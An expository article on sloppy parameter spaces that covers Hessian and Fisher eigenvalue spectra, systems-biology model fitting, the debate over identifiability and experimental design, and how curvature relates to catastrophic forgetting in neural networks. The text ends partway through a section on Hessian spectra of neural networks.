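# Sloppy parameter spaces and which weights of a model can change freely

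## Measuring how a model responds to changes in its parameters

Many mathematical models with a large number of adjustable quantities, or parameters, are sloppy, meaning that they respond strongly to a few combinations of parameter changes and barely at all to most others. Researchers first described this pattern in models of biochemical reactions, as Transtrum, Machta and colleagues (2015) recount in *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond*, and soon found it in problems as different as particle accelerator design and insect flight. The pattern is also relevant to machine learning, because neural networks tend to lose existing abilities when they train on new material. If most combinations of changes to a network's connections hardly affect those abilities, the network might be able to use those changes to learn new material.

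### Parameters, loss and training

A straight line drawn through data has two parameters, its slope and its height. An artificial neural network passes data through layers of connected nodes, and its parameters are mainly weights, the strengths of those connections. A large language model has billions of parameters. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers set these parameters in stages. In pre-training, they train the model on a very large and varied set of text or other data. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a narrower set, such as a collection of radiological images.

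Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (Martens, 2014) gives the two usual cases. For a model that predicts a quantity, the loss is half the squared error. For a model that predicts probabilities, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the right answer, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.105 and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.693. A training step computes the gradient, the list of slopes of the average loss with respect to each weight, and moves all the weights slightly in a direction that lowers the average loss.

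Training a network on a new task can raise its loss on an earlier one. *A Spectral Perspective on Catastrophic Forgetting* (Kallel, Jamoussi and colleagues, 2026) defines forgetting as the current loss on the earlier task minus the loss just after the network learned it. Predicting forgetting therefore means predicting how much a given change in the weights raises the loss on an earlier task.

### The Jacobian, the Hessian and the quadratic approximation

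The parameters form a list θ, and a change to them is a list d with one entry per parameter. The proportions between the entries of d determine its direction. The length of d, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is the distance the parameters move.

The Jacobian J is a table with a row for each output and a column for each parameter. Each entry is the derivative of that output with respect to that parameter, so a small parameter change d shifts the outputs by about Jd. Transtrum and colleagues use as their prototype a sum of decaying exponentials, such as the total signal from a mixture of radioactive substances. With two substances whose decay rates are 1.0 and 1.1, the Jacobian entries at time 1 are −0.368 and −0.333. Raising both rates by 0.01 lowers the total by 0.0070, but raising the first and lowering the second by 0.01 shifts it by only 0.00035 because the two effects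 nearly cancel.

The Hessian H is the table of second derivatives of the loss, with one entry for every pair of parameters. Where the gradient holds slopes, the Hessian holds the rates at which the slopes change, and so the curvature of the loss. Taylor's expansion, which approximates a smooth function from its derivatives at one point, gives

L(θ + d) ≈ L(θ) + g′d + ½ d′Hd

Here g is the gradient and the prime turns a column of numbers into a row, so that g′d and d′Hd are single numbers. At a minimum every slope is zero, since otherwise a small step downhill would lower the loss further. The middle term drops out, which leaves

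L(θ + d) − L(θ) ≈ ½ d′Hd

Doubling a change in the parameters therefore quadruples the resulting increase in loss. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, apply the formula to fine-tuning and rewrite the right-hand side as half the squared distance moved times the curvature along the direction of the move. Under this formula, two models whose parameters move the same distance can forget very different amounts.

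The formula holds for small changes and assumes that training has reached a minimum. Large language models meet that assumption only roughly. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) estimated the curvatures of the loss for OpenAI's open-weight model of about 120 billion parameters on a standard text collection and found that some were large and negative. The model was therefore not at a minimum of the loss on that text, though the text may not resemble OpenAI's training data.

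### The Fisher information matrix

The Hessian of a model with n parameters has n² entries, or 10¹⁸ for a billion weights, which is too many to store. Researchers instead multiply the Hessian with chosen vectors without writing it out, or use a substitute, usually the Fisher information matrix F. F measures how fast the model's predicted probabilities change with its parameters. To estimate F, researchers take an input, draw an answer at random from the model's predicted probabilities, and compute the gradient of that answer's log-probability. The outer product of this gradient with itself is an n-by-n matrix, and the average of these matrices over many inputs and draws is the estimate of F.

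Martens shows that a small change d moves the predictions by about ½ d′Fd in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The expression has the same form as the one for the loss, but F measures how far the predictions move, whether or not they were right to begin with, while H measures how much worse they score. Computing F requires inputs but no correct answers, and the curvature it gives is never negative.

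Squared error makes it easy to see when the two agree. Differentiating the loss twice gives

H = J′J + (the sum, over examples, of the error times the second derivatives of the output)

The first part is the Fisher matrix, if one treats the squared error as coming from random noise of fixed size. The second part vanishes when every error is zero or, as *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* (2025) notes, when the outputs depend linearly on the parameters. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, extend the result to the other common losses and bound the gap between H and F by the size of the remaining errors. Couto, Mourão and colleagues (2025), in *A Teacher-Student Perspective on the Dynamics of Learning Near the Optimal Point*, study a "student" network that learns to copy a "teacher"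 of identical design. A perfect fit therefore exists, and H equals F there. Ordinary networks only come close to a perfect fit. Work on forgetting still uses F in place of H. For example, *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) writes the rise in an old task's loss as ½ d′Fd.

Many programs take a riskier shortcut by using the correct answer from the training data where the definition calls for a random draw from the model. Practitioners call the result the "empirical Fisher". With squared error, this substitution multiplies each example's contribution by its squared error, so at a perfect fit the matrix shrinks to zero while the real curvature does not. Kunstner and colleagues point out that other programmers have re-implemented well-known algorithms with this substitution, and that some papers call the result the Fisher, without the word "empirical".

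### Eigenvectors and eigenvalues

Because H is symmetric, one can always find n mutually perpendicular directions v₁, …, vₙ, called eigenvectors, that the matrix only stretches: Hvᵢ = λᵢvᵢ. The stretching factor λᵢ is the eigenvalue of that direction, and the list of all n eigenvalues is the spectrum. Any change d splits into a distance c₁ along v₁, a distance c₂ along v₂ and so on. The cross terms vanish, and the rise in loss becomes a plain sum:

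½ d′Hd = ½ (λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + … + λₙcₙ²)

Each eigenvector is in this sense an independent direction with a sensitivity of its own. If the loss may rise by at most e, a move along a single eigenvector can go as far as

c = √(2e/λ)

A direction with a large eigenvalue is called stiff, and one with a small eigenvalue is called sloppy, though machine-learning papers usually say "flat" or "low-curvature" instead of sloppy. *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* (Gutenkunst, Casey and colleagues, 2007) represents the lines of equal model behaviour as ellipses whose axes lie along the eigenvectors. The ellipses are short along stiff directions and long along sloppy ones.

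Eigenvalues also determine how quickly training changes each combination of parameters. Couto and colleagues derive that, near a minimum, gradient descent shrinks the remaining deviation along each eigenvector in proportion to e^(−λt), where λ is the eigenvalue and t is training time. A deviation along a direction with eigenvalue 100 therefore shrinks a million times faster than one along a direction with eigenvalue 0.0001. As a result, the stiff combinations converge early in training, while the sloppy ones stay close to where they started.

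### An example with two weights

Suppose a model has two weights, its Hessian has eigenvalues 100 and 0.0001, and the loss may rise by at most 0.005. For a model that predicts probabilities, a rise of 0.005 lowers the typical probability of the right answer by about half a percent.

Suppose first that each eigenvector lies along one weight. The first weight can then move by √(0.01/100) = 0.01 and the second by √(0.01/0.0001) = 10. We can therefore preserve the model's behaviour simply by freezing the first weight and letting the second vary within its range.

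If we rotate the eigenvectors by 45 degrees, the stiff direction raises both weights equally, and the sloppy direction raises one weight while lowering the other by the same amount. The eigenvalues stay the same, but the Hessian's diagonal entries are now both 50.00005 and its off-diagonal entries are both 49.99995. When only one weight changes, the curvature is that weight's diagonal entry.

| Change | Curvature along it | Tolerated distance |
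|---|---|---|
| Both weights up equally | 100 | 0.01 |
| Either weight alone | 50.00005 | about 0.014 |
| One up, the other down equally | 0.0001 | 10 |

Raising one weight by 7.07 and lowering the other by 7.07 increases the loss by only 0.005, even though testing the weights one at a time would suggest that neither can change freely. This slack is reflected in the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian, which a separate score for each weight leaves out. The two changes must be nearly equal in size. If they differ by 0.014, or one part in five hundred, the mismatch adds a component of 0.01 along the stiff direction, and the rise in loss doubles.

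Real networks contain such tilted pairs. Language models multiply some of their signals by learned scale factors, and *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (2026) derives the Hessian for a weight w and a scale factor γ in a simplified setting where only their product matters. At the best fit, its eigenvalues are γ² + w² and zero. When w and γ both equal 1, the stiff direction raises both equally and the flat direction raises one while lowering the other by the same amount, as in the 45-degree case. Gutenkunst and colleagues report that in biological models, too, very few individual parameters are themselves sloppy directions.

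The eigenvalues depend on the units of the parameters. Transtrum and colleagues observe that converting a rate from hertz to kilohertz changes the eigenvalues but none of the predictions. In the untilted example, measuring the second weight in units a thousand times larger raises its eigenvalue from 0.0001 to 100, and the model no longer looks sloppy. An eigenvalue is therefore meaningful only relative to a way of measuring distance between parameter settings. For network weights, this distance is usually calculated from their raw numerical values.

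### Null spaces and singular vectors

Moving along a sloppy direction raises the loss slowly, but a large enough move still exceeds the allowance. In the two-weight example, a move of 100 along the sloppy direction raises the loss by 0.5, which is a hundred times the allowance. The null space is stricter, containing only the parameter changes that have exactly zero effect on a stated set of outputs. If the outputs depend linearly on the parameters, it consists of the solutions of Jd = 0. A model with three weights and two measured outputs always has at least one such direction, and measuring a third output can remove it. A direction with a zero eigenvalue may still lie outside the null space, because the eigenvalue describes only the effect of very small moves. For example, if w and γ are both 1, raising one and lowering the other by 0.1 changes their product from 1 to 0.99.

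Since the full Hessian of a large network is out of reach, many researchers look at the weight matrices themselves. A layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, and the singular value decomposition splits that matrix into simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁′ + σ₂u₂v₂′ + …

*Towards Continual Learning* (Chavan, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) explains how to read the singular value decomposition of a layer's weight matrix. Each part of the decomposition takes the component of the input along a right singular vector vᵢ, scales it by the singular value σᵢ, and writes the result along a left singular vector uᵢ. The singular vectors with the largest singular values are the layer's principal directions.

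The decomposition measures something different from the Hessian, although it is an attractive substitute because it needs neither data nor a loss. A singular value measures how strongly a layer currently passes on a signal, whereas the Hessian measures how changing the layer affects the loss, to second order. Adding c·uv′ to W changes the output by c(v′x)u, which depends on how strongly the inputs point along v and not on the old singular value there. Weak singular directions are therefore safe to change only to the extent that the inputs that matter rarely point along them, or that the resulting change has little effect on the rest of the network. The term "null space" can also mislead. *Memory-Free Continual Learning with Null Space Adaptation for Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses "intrinsic null space" for the directions left over once the largest singular values account for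 a chosen share of the sum of squared singular values. The singular values of those remaining directions are small but generally not zero.

### Cheap directions and new learning

*PLATE* (2026) concludes from the quadratic formula that we can limit the worst possible forgetting by allowing only weight changes that avoid the high-curvature directions of the old loss. In the two-weight example, this means allowing only the trade-off between the weights, which reduces the worst curvature from 100 to 0.0001.

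Such a rule protects the old task but doesn't ensure progress on the new one, which has its own loss and gradient. *CGaLore* (2026) accounts for both tasks by multiplying the new task's gradient by the inverse of the old task's Hessian, which divides each component of the gradient by the matching eigenvalue. If the new gradient has a component of 1 along both directions of the example, the result has 0.01 along the stiff one and 10,000 along the sloppy one, so nearly all of the movement is in the direction that raises the old task's loss least. If the new gradient has no sloppy component, the result has none either. It is an open question whether a model can learn new tasks through the nearly free combinations, or whether new tasks require changes along the same stiff directions that the old abilities depend on.

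## Stiff and sloppy directions in systems biology models

Systems biology models describe how the amounts of different molecules in a cell change over time. A typical model has one differential equation for each kind of molecule, which combines the rates of the reactions that make, alter or remove it. Most of the parameters are rate constants, which set the speed of a reaction, or saturation constants, which set the concentration at which an enzyme nears its top speed. Biologists can rarely measure these constants inside a living cell, and a value from a test tube may not hold there, so they often adjust all the unknown parameters together until the model's curves match measured ones. A group centred at Cornell University came across sloppiness while fitting models this way.

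### A signalling model with 48 parameters

*The statistical mechanics of complex signaling networks* (Brown, Hill and colleagues, 2004) models how PC12 cells, a line of rat tumour cells, respond to two external proteins. Epidermal growth factor (EGF) makes the cells divide, while nerve growth factor (NGF) makes them develop into nerve-like cells. Both act through the same chain of signalling proteins, which ends in Erk. EGF activates Erk only briefly, but NGF keeps it active. The model has 28 differential equations and 48 parameters.

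The team fitted the model to 68 data points from 14 time series, which four laboratories had collected. Because the laboratories reported protein activity in different units, the team also had to fit 11 scale factors, which made 59 unknowns in all. The cost C was half the sum of the squared mismatches between model and data, with each mismatch divided by the error bar of its data point. The team sampled many parameter sets instead of keeping only the best fit, using a long random walk that visited each set in proportion to e^(−C). They kept 704 independent sets out of more than 15,000. For each prediction, they ran the model with all 704 sets and used the spread of the results as the uncertainty.

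The fit left every parameter almost unknown. *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, 2007) reports that each of the 48 confidence intervals spanned more than a factor of 50. The predictions were much tighter. Brown's team had suspected that one branch of the network, which runs through an enzyme called PI3K, kept the response to EGF brief. If so, blocking PI3K should prolong the response and might turn EGF into a signal for nerve-like development. The model instead predicted, with all 704 parameter sets, that the response would stay brief. It did stay brief when the team treated real cells with a drug that inhibits PI3K, though the comparison was only qualitative.

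Brown and colleagues explain this with a simple binding reaction, in which two molecules join at one rate and separate at another. In many settings, only the ratio of the two rates affects the rest of the cell. Doubling both rates then has no noticeable effect, so data on the cell's behaviour can determine the ratio but not the individual rates. The eigenvectors of the full model are similar combinations, usually of more than two rates. About 80% of these combinations varied by more than a factor of ten across the 704 sets. The stiffest was roughly a ratio between the rates that switch off two proteins, Ras and Raf, and the rates that switch them on. Mutations in these proteins are a well-known cause of cancer, so in this case the stiff direction involved a part of the network that biologists already knew to be critical.

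The model's apparent sensitivity also depended on which outputs the team counted. They called a parameter robust if changing it alone by a factor of two hardly worsened the fit. Of the 48 parameters, 37 failed this test when the team scored the model on all the measured proteins, but only 9 failed when they scored it on Erk alone. Many parameters could therefore change with little effect on the final output but still disrupt the steps in between.

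The team also speculated that mutations that add up to a move along a sloppy direction would leave important signals intact, while mutations along a stiff direction would let an organism adapt to new conditions.

### The survey of 17 models

Because one model could have been a special case, Gutenkunst and colleagues collected 17 published models, mostly from a public database, with between about ten and more than two hundred parameters. The models covered cell division, daily rhythms, metabolism and signalling in organisms from bacteria to humans, and included the PC12 model. For most of them, the original modellers had neither measured nor systematically fitted the parameters.

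Since there was no common set of real data, the survey compared each model with itself. Let θ* be the published parameters and y(θ, t) the amount of some molecule at time t. The cost of moving to other parameters θ is

χ²(θ) = the average of ½ [(y(θ, t) − y(θ*, t)) / σ]²

The average runs over time, all the molecules in the model and, where feasible, all the experimental conditions in the original paper. The scale σ is the largest amount the molecule reaches, so scarce molecules count as much as abundant ones. The cost is zero at θ* by construction, so the Hessian equals the Fisher information matrix. The results therefore describe an ideal case in which the model is exactly right and an experimenter can measure every molecule continuously.

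The survey took derivatives with respect to the logarithms of the parameters:

H_jk = d²χ² / (d log θ_j · d log θ_k)

A step of 0.01 in the logarithm is a change of about 1% in the parameter, whatever its size or units. Converting a rate from per second to per hour adds a constant to its logarithm, which leaves the eigenvalues unchanged. Using logarithms is still a choice about how to measure distance, because it treats doubling any parameter as an equally large step.

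In 16 of the 17 models, the eigenvalues spanned more than a factor of a million. The sloppiest combination could therefore move more than a thousand times as far as the stiffest for the same change in behaviour. The eigenvalues were also spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no gap between important and unimportant combinations, so a modeller who calls some directions "free" has to choose the cutoff.

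The survey also measured whether the sloppy directions lined up with single parameters. For each parameter it compared two distances at a fixed cost. The intersection I is how far the parameter can move while all the others stay fixed, and the projection P is how far it can move if the others shift to compensate:

I ∝ 1/√(H_ii)  and  P ∝ √((H⁻¹)_ii)

If an eigenvector lies exactly along the parameter, the two are equal and I/P is 1. In the tilted two-weight example of the previous section, each weight can move 0.014 alone and about 7 when the other compensates, which gives a ratio of 0.002. Very few parameters in the 17 models had ratios near 1. The eigenvectors usually mixed many parameters, and even the stiff ones included parameters of little importance, so modellers generally could not use the sloppy directions to decide which parameters to ignore.

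Two checks suggest that the pattern is not an artefact of the method. When Gutenkunst and colleagues set every rate constant and concentration in the PC12 model to 1, the eigenvalues still covered five powers of ten, which suggests that the spread does not come only from the wide range of reaction speeds and concentrations in a cell. An earlier analysis of random walks in the same model had also found a similar hierarchy of stiff and sloppy directions, and it covered large parameter changes as well as the small ones that the Hessian describes.

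The Hessian was less reliable for predicting how far the parameters could move. In their companion paper on falsifiable predictions, Gutenkunst and colleagues used the Hessian to estimate the uncertainty of one prediction of the PC12 model, and the estimate was far larger than the one from the random walk. Along a sloppy direction the second-order term is tiny, so the higher-order terms that the Hessian leaves out eventually limit the movement. The team also had to recompute the Fisher matrix periodically during the walk, because otherwise too many of the proposed steps led to parameters that fit the data poorly. The region of good fits was narrow and curved, so a direction that was sloppy at the starting point did not stay sloppy indefinitely.

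### Fitting everything together or measuring each parameter

Even plentiful, ideal data can leave many parameters of a sloppy model uncertain. For each model, the survey assumed 100 data points per parameter, each with an error of 10%, and calculated the resulting confidence intervals. In most of the models, many parameters still had an uncertainty above 100%, meaning that the top of the interval was more than twice the bottom.

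The alternative is to measure each parameter directly. Gutenkunst and colleagues calculated how precise those measurements would have to be for the PC12 model to predict Erk's response to EGF with PI3K blocked. Only 24 of the 48 parameters affect that prediction, but an experimenter would have to measure all 24 to within 25% to make it about as precise as the original fit did. Measuring even one parameter that precisely in a living cell would have been hard at the time.

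In the next scenario, 23 of the parameters were known this well, but the last, the rate at which Raf activates the next protein in the chain, was known only to within a factor of 1,000. The prediction became too vague to be useful, even though every parameter, including this rate, was better known than after the original fit. The same happened for about 18 of the 24 parameters when each in turn was the poorly known one.

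Measuring parameters separately gives independent errors, so the plausible parameter values spread in all directions, including the stiff ones. When the model is instead fitted to its overall behaviour, the errors compensate for one another and the plausible values lie along the sloppy directions. This compensation is also why modellers can succeed with rough guesses for most parameters. According to Gutenkunst and colleagues, tuning one key parameter for each stiff direction can be enough, however poor the other values are.

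According to Transtrum and colleagues, fitting a model to data constrains its predictions only if they depend on the same stiff parameter combinations as the measurements. If the outcome of a new experiment depends on a combination that the existing data barely constrain, the model's prediction will be very uncertain, however well it fits those data.

### Why the eigenvalues spread so widely

Waterfall, Casey and colleagues (2006), in *The sloppy model universality class and the Vandermonde matrix*, looked for the origin of the pattern in simpler problems. Their first was the previous section's mixture of radioactive substances, a sum of decaying exponentials. If the parameters are the logarithms of the decay rates γ and the observation times are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, the entries of the Hessian are proportional to

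γ_i γ_j / (γ_i + γ_j)²

For the earlier pair with rates of 1.0 and 1.1, the diagonal entries are 0.25 and the off-diagonal entries are 0.2494. The eigenvalues are 0.4994 and 0.0006, a ratio of about 880. The ratio is this large because the two decay curves have nearly the same shape. With rates of 1 and 10, the curves look quite different and the ratio is only 2.

A model with more substances has more ways to compensate for a change in one of them. Waterfall's team calculated the eigenvalues for 12 common radioactive substances with half-lives under 100 days. Each eigenvalue was nearly ten times smaller than the one before, and the smallest was ten billion times smaller than the largest. The calculation assumed the correct model and a complete record of the signal, so a wrong model or missing data can't explain this spread.

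Polynomial fitting shows the same effect, but there it is easy to remove. We can write a curve between x = 0 and x = 1 as a + bx + cx² + …, with the coefficients as parameters. The functions x, x² and x³ all rise from 0 to 1, so they can partly replace one another. The largest eigenvalue is about 19 times the smallest for a straight line, 524 times for a quadratic and 15,500 times for a cubic. If we instead write the same curves as sums of shifted, normalized Legendre polynomials, which have clearly different shapes, and use those coefficients as parameters, all the eigenvalues are equal.

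Sloppiness in this example comes entirely from the choice of parameters. For cell models, Waterfall and colleagues argue that a change of parameters that removes sloppiness is hard to find and may be of little use. The change is nonlinear and often ambiguous, and rate constants have a physical meaning that arbitrary mixtures of them lack. Drugs and mutations also act on particular reactions. Biologists therefore need to know what can change in terms of the ordinary parameters.

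#### The Vandermonde argument

The next step is to explain why the eigenvalues should be evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Suppose that a model has N parameters with interchangeable roles, so that swapping any two leaves the outputs the same. Suppose also that all of them lie close to a common value, with parameter j differing from it by a small amount ε_j. Because the order of the parameters is irrelevant, the outputs can depend on them only through the sums

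μ₁ = Σ ε_j,  μ₂ = Σ ε_j²,  μ₃ = Σ ε_j³, and so on.

Changing parameter j changes μ_k at the rate k·ε_j^(k−1). By the chain rule, the Jacobian is a product J = AV. The matrix A describes how the outputs respond to the sums, and V is the Vandermonde matrix, whose rows are successive powers of the deviations:

1, 1, 1, …
ε₁, ε₂, ε₃, …
ε₁², ε₂², ε₃², …

If the deviations are all about as large as some small number ε, each row is smaller than the one above it by a factor of about ε. Raising all the parameters together changes μ₁ and has a full-sized effect. Raising some and lowering others so that μ₁ stays fixed can act only through μ₂ and the later sums, and its effect is smaller by a factor of ε. A change that keeps both μ₁ and μ₂ fixed has an effect smaller by ε². At a perfect fit the Hessian is J′J, so the eigenvalues go as the squares of these effects:

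1, ε², ε⁴, ε⁶, …

The ratio between neighbouring eigenvalues is constant, so they are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. With ε = 0.1, each eigenvalue is about a hundred times smaller than the last, and the eigenvalues of a 12-parameter model would span about 22 powers of ten.

Waterfall and colleagues derived the bound on the eigenvalues from a conjecture about matrices, which they supported with numerical tests. The conjecture follows from Ostrowski's theorem, a classical result about eigenvalues, so that step is sound. Their assumption that the parameters are interchangeable and close together is weaker, because no real cell model satisfies it. Waterfall and colleagues suggest that real models contain several hidden groups of parameters that can compensate for one another within each group. As support, they showed that exponentials with a very wide range of decay rates have the same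 irregular spacing of eigenvalues as several narrow groups superimposed. The spectra of real models are similarly irregular. The Vandermonde argument thus proves that one kind of model must be sloppy and makes it plausible that the rest are too.

#### Fitting a plane

Having many parameters does not by itself make a model sloppy. Waterfall and colleagues fitted a plane with 48 coefficients to 68 random data points, the same numbers as in the PC12 model. The eigenvalues were broadly similar in size. Random-matrix theory gives an expected ratio of about 130 between the largest and the smallest, compared with more than a million for the cell models.

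Each coefficient of the plane multiplies a different input, and in random data the inputs vary independently. Changing one coefficient therefore affects the predictions in a way that changes to the others cannot easily cancel. The polynomial is also linear in its coefficients, but it is sloppy because x, x² and x³ rise and fall together. Sloppiness depends on how similar the effects of the parameters are, so data with strongly correlated inputs would spread the eigenvalues of a plane as well.

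### Hyper-ribbons

Transtrum and colleagues explain sloppiness without assuming that parameters are interchangeable. They treat a model's predictions at a series of measurement times as the coordinates of a point. Each parameter setting gives one point, and the points for all possible settings form a surface that contains everything the model can predict at those times.

A mixture of three radioactive substances illustrates the shape of this surface. If each substance contributes 1 to the signal at time 0, the total at time 1 can be anything between 0 and 3. If that total is 1, the total at time 2 must lie between 0.33 and 1. If the total at time 2 is 0.5, the total at time 3 must lie between 0.25 and 0.306. The width of the possible range shrinks from 3 to 0.67 to 0.056, because a smooth curve that passes through known points can vary little near them.

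The set of possible predictions is therefore long in one direction, much narrower in the next and very thin in the third, like a ribbon. With more parameters, the set has more directions, and its width shrinks by a roughly constant factor from each to the next. Transtrum's team calls this shape a hyper-ribbon. For outputs that vary smoothly with a single quantity such as time, interpolation theorems guarantee that the widths shrink this way. For other models, the evidence comes from numerical measurements of the widths.

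The widths are distances between predictions, so they do not depend on the units of the parameters. This answers the objection that rescaling the parameters can produce any set of eigenvalues. Transtrum and colleagues found that when the parameters are expressed as logarithms, the square roots of the eigenvalues are a reliable guide to the widths. In such cases the spread of the eigenvalues reflects a real property of the model's behaviour.

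The ribbon also has edges. In the three-substance example, the signal of 0.25 at time 3 lies on an edge because it requires one substance to decay infinitely fast. The decay rate becomes infinite there, but the predictions stay finite. Transtrum and colleagues use such edges to simplify models. They find the sloppiest combination of parameters, follow it to an edge, replace the model with the simpler one that holds there, and refit the remaining parameters. Each round removes one parameter. In one round on the PC12 model, a reaction rate and a saturation constant both went to infinity while their ratio stayed finite, so the ratio could replace them both. Repeated rounds reduced the model from 48 parameters to 12. The smaller model fits the same data, makes the same predictions and is no longer sloppy. Those experiments could therefore be described with a quarter as many parameters, although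 many of the original 48 still contribute to the remaining 12.

### Sloppiness and identifiability

Sloppiness and unidentifiability are different properties, although some researchers came to use "sloppy" to mean that the parameters cannot be determined, because sloppy models so often have uncertain parameters. A parameter is structurally identifiable if perfect, noise-free data would determine its value, and practically identifiable if the available noisy data determine it with reasonable precision. Practical identifiability depends on the size of the eigenvalues relative to the noise, whereas sloppiness depends only on their size relative to one another.

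White, Tolman and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems* that all four combinations occur. The table gives an invented spectrum for each, scaled so that noise hides any parameter combination with an eigenvalue well below 1.

| Example eigenvalues | Sloppy? | Parameters identifiable in practice? |
|---|---|---|
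| 100, 1, 0.01, 0.0001 | Yes | No |
| 10⁸, 10⁶, 10⁴, 100 | Yes | Yes |
| 200, 100, 0.0002, 0.0001 | No | No |
| 400, 300, 200, 100 | No | Yes |

The first case is the usual one in systems biology. The second has the same ratios as the first, but the data are a million times more informative. In the third, a clear gap separates the parameter combinations that matter from those that do not, which happens when some reactions are far faster than the rest. Linear fits such as the plane often belong to the fourth.

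*Sloppy models can be identifiable* (Chis, Banga and Balsa-Canto, 2014) tested the distinction on six sloppy models, including the PC12 model. All six were structurally identifiable, at least locally, meaning that no other parameter values close to the true ones would give exactly the same outputs. The PC12 test assumed that an experimenter could observe all 28 molecular quantities. Under that assumption, none of the model's sloppy directions belongs to the null space. Each changes the outputs slightly, and sufficiently good data would reveal the change.

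They also showed that a sloppy model can have well-determined parameters in practice. In one example, a chain of 14 reactions with 16 parameters, they added simulated experiments chosen to be informative. The average confidence interval was then 4.7% and the widest 10.5%, but the model was still sloppy. In another example, a network of six genes, they compared experiments chosen to raise the smallest eigenvalue with experiments chosen to make the eigenvalue spectrum as narrow as possible. The narrower spectrum came with worse parameter estimates, with an average interval of 22.8% against 16.9%, so reducing sloppiness is a different goal from estimating the parameters well.

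These results contradict the strongest reading of the 2007 survey, that sloppiness makes precise parameter values unattainable. They do not affect its measurements of the spectra or its finding that good predictions do not require precise parameters.

### Whether better experiments remove sloppiness

The critics also argued that the spectrum depends as much on the experiment as on the model. In the chain of 14 reactions, Chis and colleagues kept the number of data points at 56 and varied only which molecules they measured. When they measured the first and last molecules, the eigenvalues spanned about 20 powers of ten. When they measured all 14, the span fell to about 6.

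Tönsing, Timmer and Kreutz (2014), in *Cause and Cure of Sloppiness in Ordinary Differential Equation Models*, traced sloppiness to the Jacobian, which has one row for each measurement. They began with random, independent entries for 30 parameters and 100 measurements, and the eigenvalues spanned about one power of ten. When they made neighbouring rows similar, as they are when an experimenter measures the same molecule at closely spaced times, the span grew to about four powers of ten. They then split the rows into blocks, one for each experiment, and set most entries to zero, since many measurements do not depend on most parameters. With suitable settings, the eigenvalues covered about six powers of ten, fairly evenly. The spectra of these simulated matrices looked like those in the 17-model survey, even though the matrices contained no biology. Tönsing and colleagues note that the survey's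 continuous time courses are an extreme case of dense sampling, which favours sloppiness.

They then tried to remove the sloppiness by choosing which measurements to make. Their simulated gene network had 29 parameters, and combining 12 observable molecules, 10 time points and 442 ways of disturbing the network gave 53,040 possible measurements. A search algorithm picked 54 of these, which gave eigenvalues spanning only 1.74 powers of ten. Choosing 1,000 measurements at random gave a span of about 3 powers of ten. They concluded that sloppiness is not a general property of this class of models.

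The design would be hard to carry out in a laboratory. The search used the true parameter values, which a real experimenter does not know in advance. It also rescaled every measurement to carry the same total sensitivity, assuming experimenters can repeat weak measurements until their errors are small enough. Many of the candidate measurements required two simultaneous changes to the cell's genes. The result shows that non-sloppy experiments exist for the model, but it is weaker evidence on whether biologists will often be able to perform them.

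Gutenkunst and colleagues had already accepted part of this criticism, noting in 2007 that experiments designed to isolate and measure each parameter would not give a sloppy spectrum. The remaining disagreement is about which measurements count as normal. A direction is sloppy only with respect to a particular set of outputs, and adding outputs can make it stiff. Anyone who plans to change a model along its sloppy directions therefore needs those outputs to include every behaviour worth preserving.

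The critics also found no agreed threshold for calling a model sloppy. Chis and colleagues called a model sloppy if its eigenvalues spanned more than about three powers of ten. Tönsing and colleagues noted that earlier papers gave no precise threshold, and called a model sloppy if the span was six or more powers of ten and not sloppy if it was three or less. A model that spans four powers of ten is sloppy by the first rule and falls between the two categories of the second. This matters little for models that span ten powers of ten, but it makes claims that sloppiness is universal harder to test near the threshold.

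#### When a better experiment makes a worse model

The PC12 model also became the test case for experimental design. As White and colleagues recount, Apgar and co-workers searched about 164,000 possible experiments and found five that together would determine all 48 parameters to within 10%. Each experiment left different parameter combinations uncertain, so the five together could constrain them all. Apgar's team only simulated the experiments. In a published comment, Chandra, Transtrum and Sethna objected that the model would remain sloppy even after these experiments and that the plan needed too much data.

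White's team raised a deeper problem with Apgar's calculation, which assumed that the PC12 model is correct. Every model of a cell leaves things out. The PC12 model, for instance, uses a standard approximation for enzyme reactions that omits the steps in which the enzyme binds its target, forms a temporary complex and releases the product. White and colleagues wrote out these steps, which raised the number of parameters from 48 to 70, and used the larger model as a stand-in for the real cell. They could then generate data from it and test how well the simpler model performed.

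The larger model was also sloppy on data like those Brown's team had used. Its 22 additional eigenvalues were mixed in with the others rather than grouped at the bottom of the spectrum, where they could be ignored. This complicates experimental design. The original measurements barely depended on the details that the simpler model omitted, so leaving them out did no harm. But experiments chosen to reveal the simpler model's sloppy parameter combinations can also reveal those details, which the simpler model has no parameters to account for.

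In the simulations, fitting the simpler model to the optimally chosen experiments made its parameter values precise, but it predicted worse than it had when its parameters were loosely constrained. White's team found the same loss of accuracy in models of how cells repair damaged DNA. Both tests used few models, and the "real cell" in the PC12 test was a simplification, so the loss of accuracy in an actual experiment could be larger or smaller. The team recommends comparing several models of different levels of detail instead of trying to estimate every parameter of one precisely.

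## Uneven sensitivity in artificial neural networks

Trained neural networks are at least as unevenly sensitive as the systems biology models, but their spectra usually look different. A few outlier eigenvalues are far larger than the rest, nearly all of which lie close to zero in what researchers call the bulk.

### Outliers and bulk

Levent Sagun and co-workers described this split in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2016), using networks small enough that they could compute the whole Hessian. After training, many eigenvalues were zero and a few were well separated from the rest. The spectrum looked very different when they replaced pictures of handwritten digits with random patterns, so they concluded that the separate eigenvalues depend on the data.

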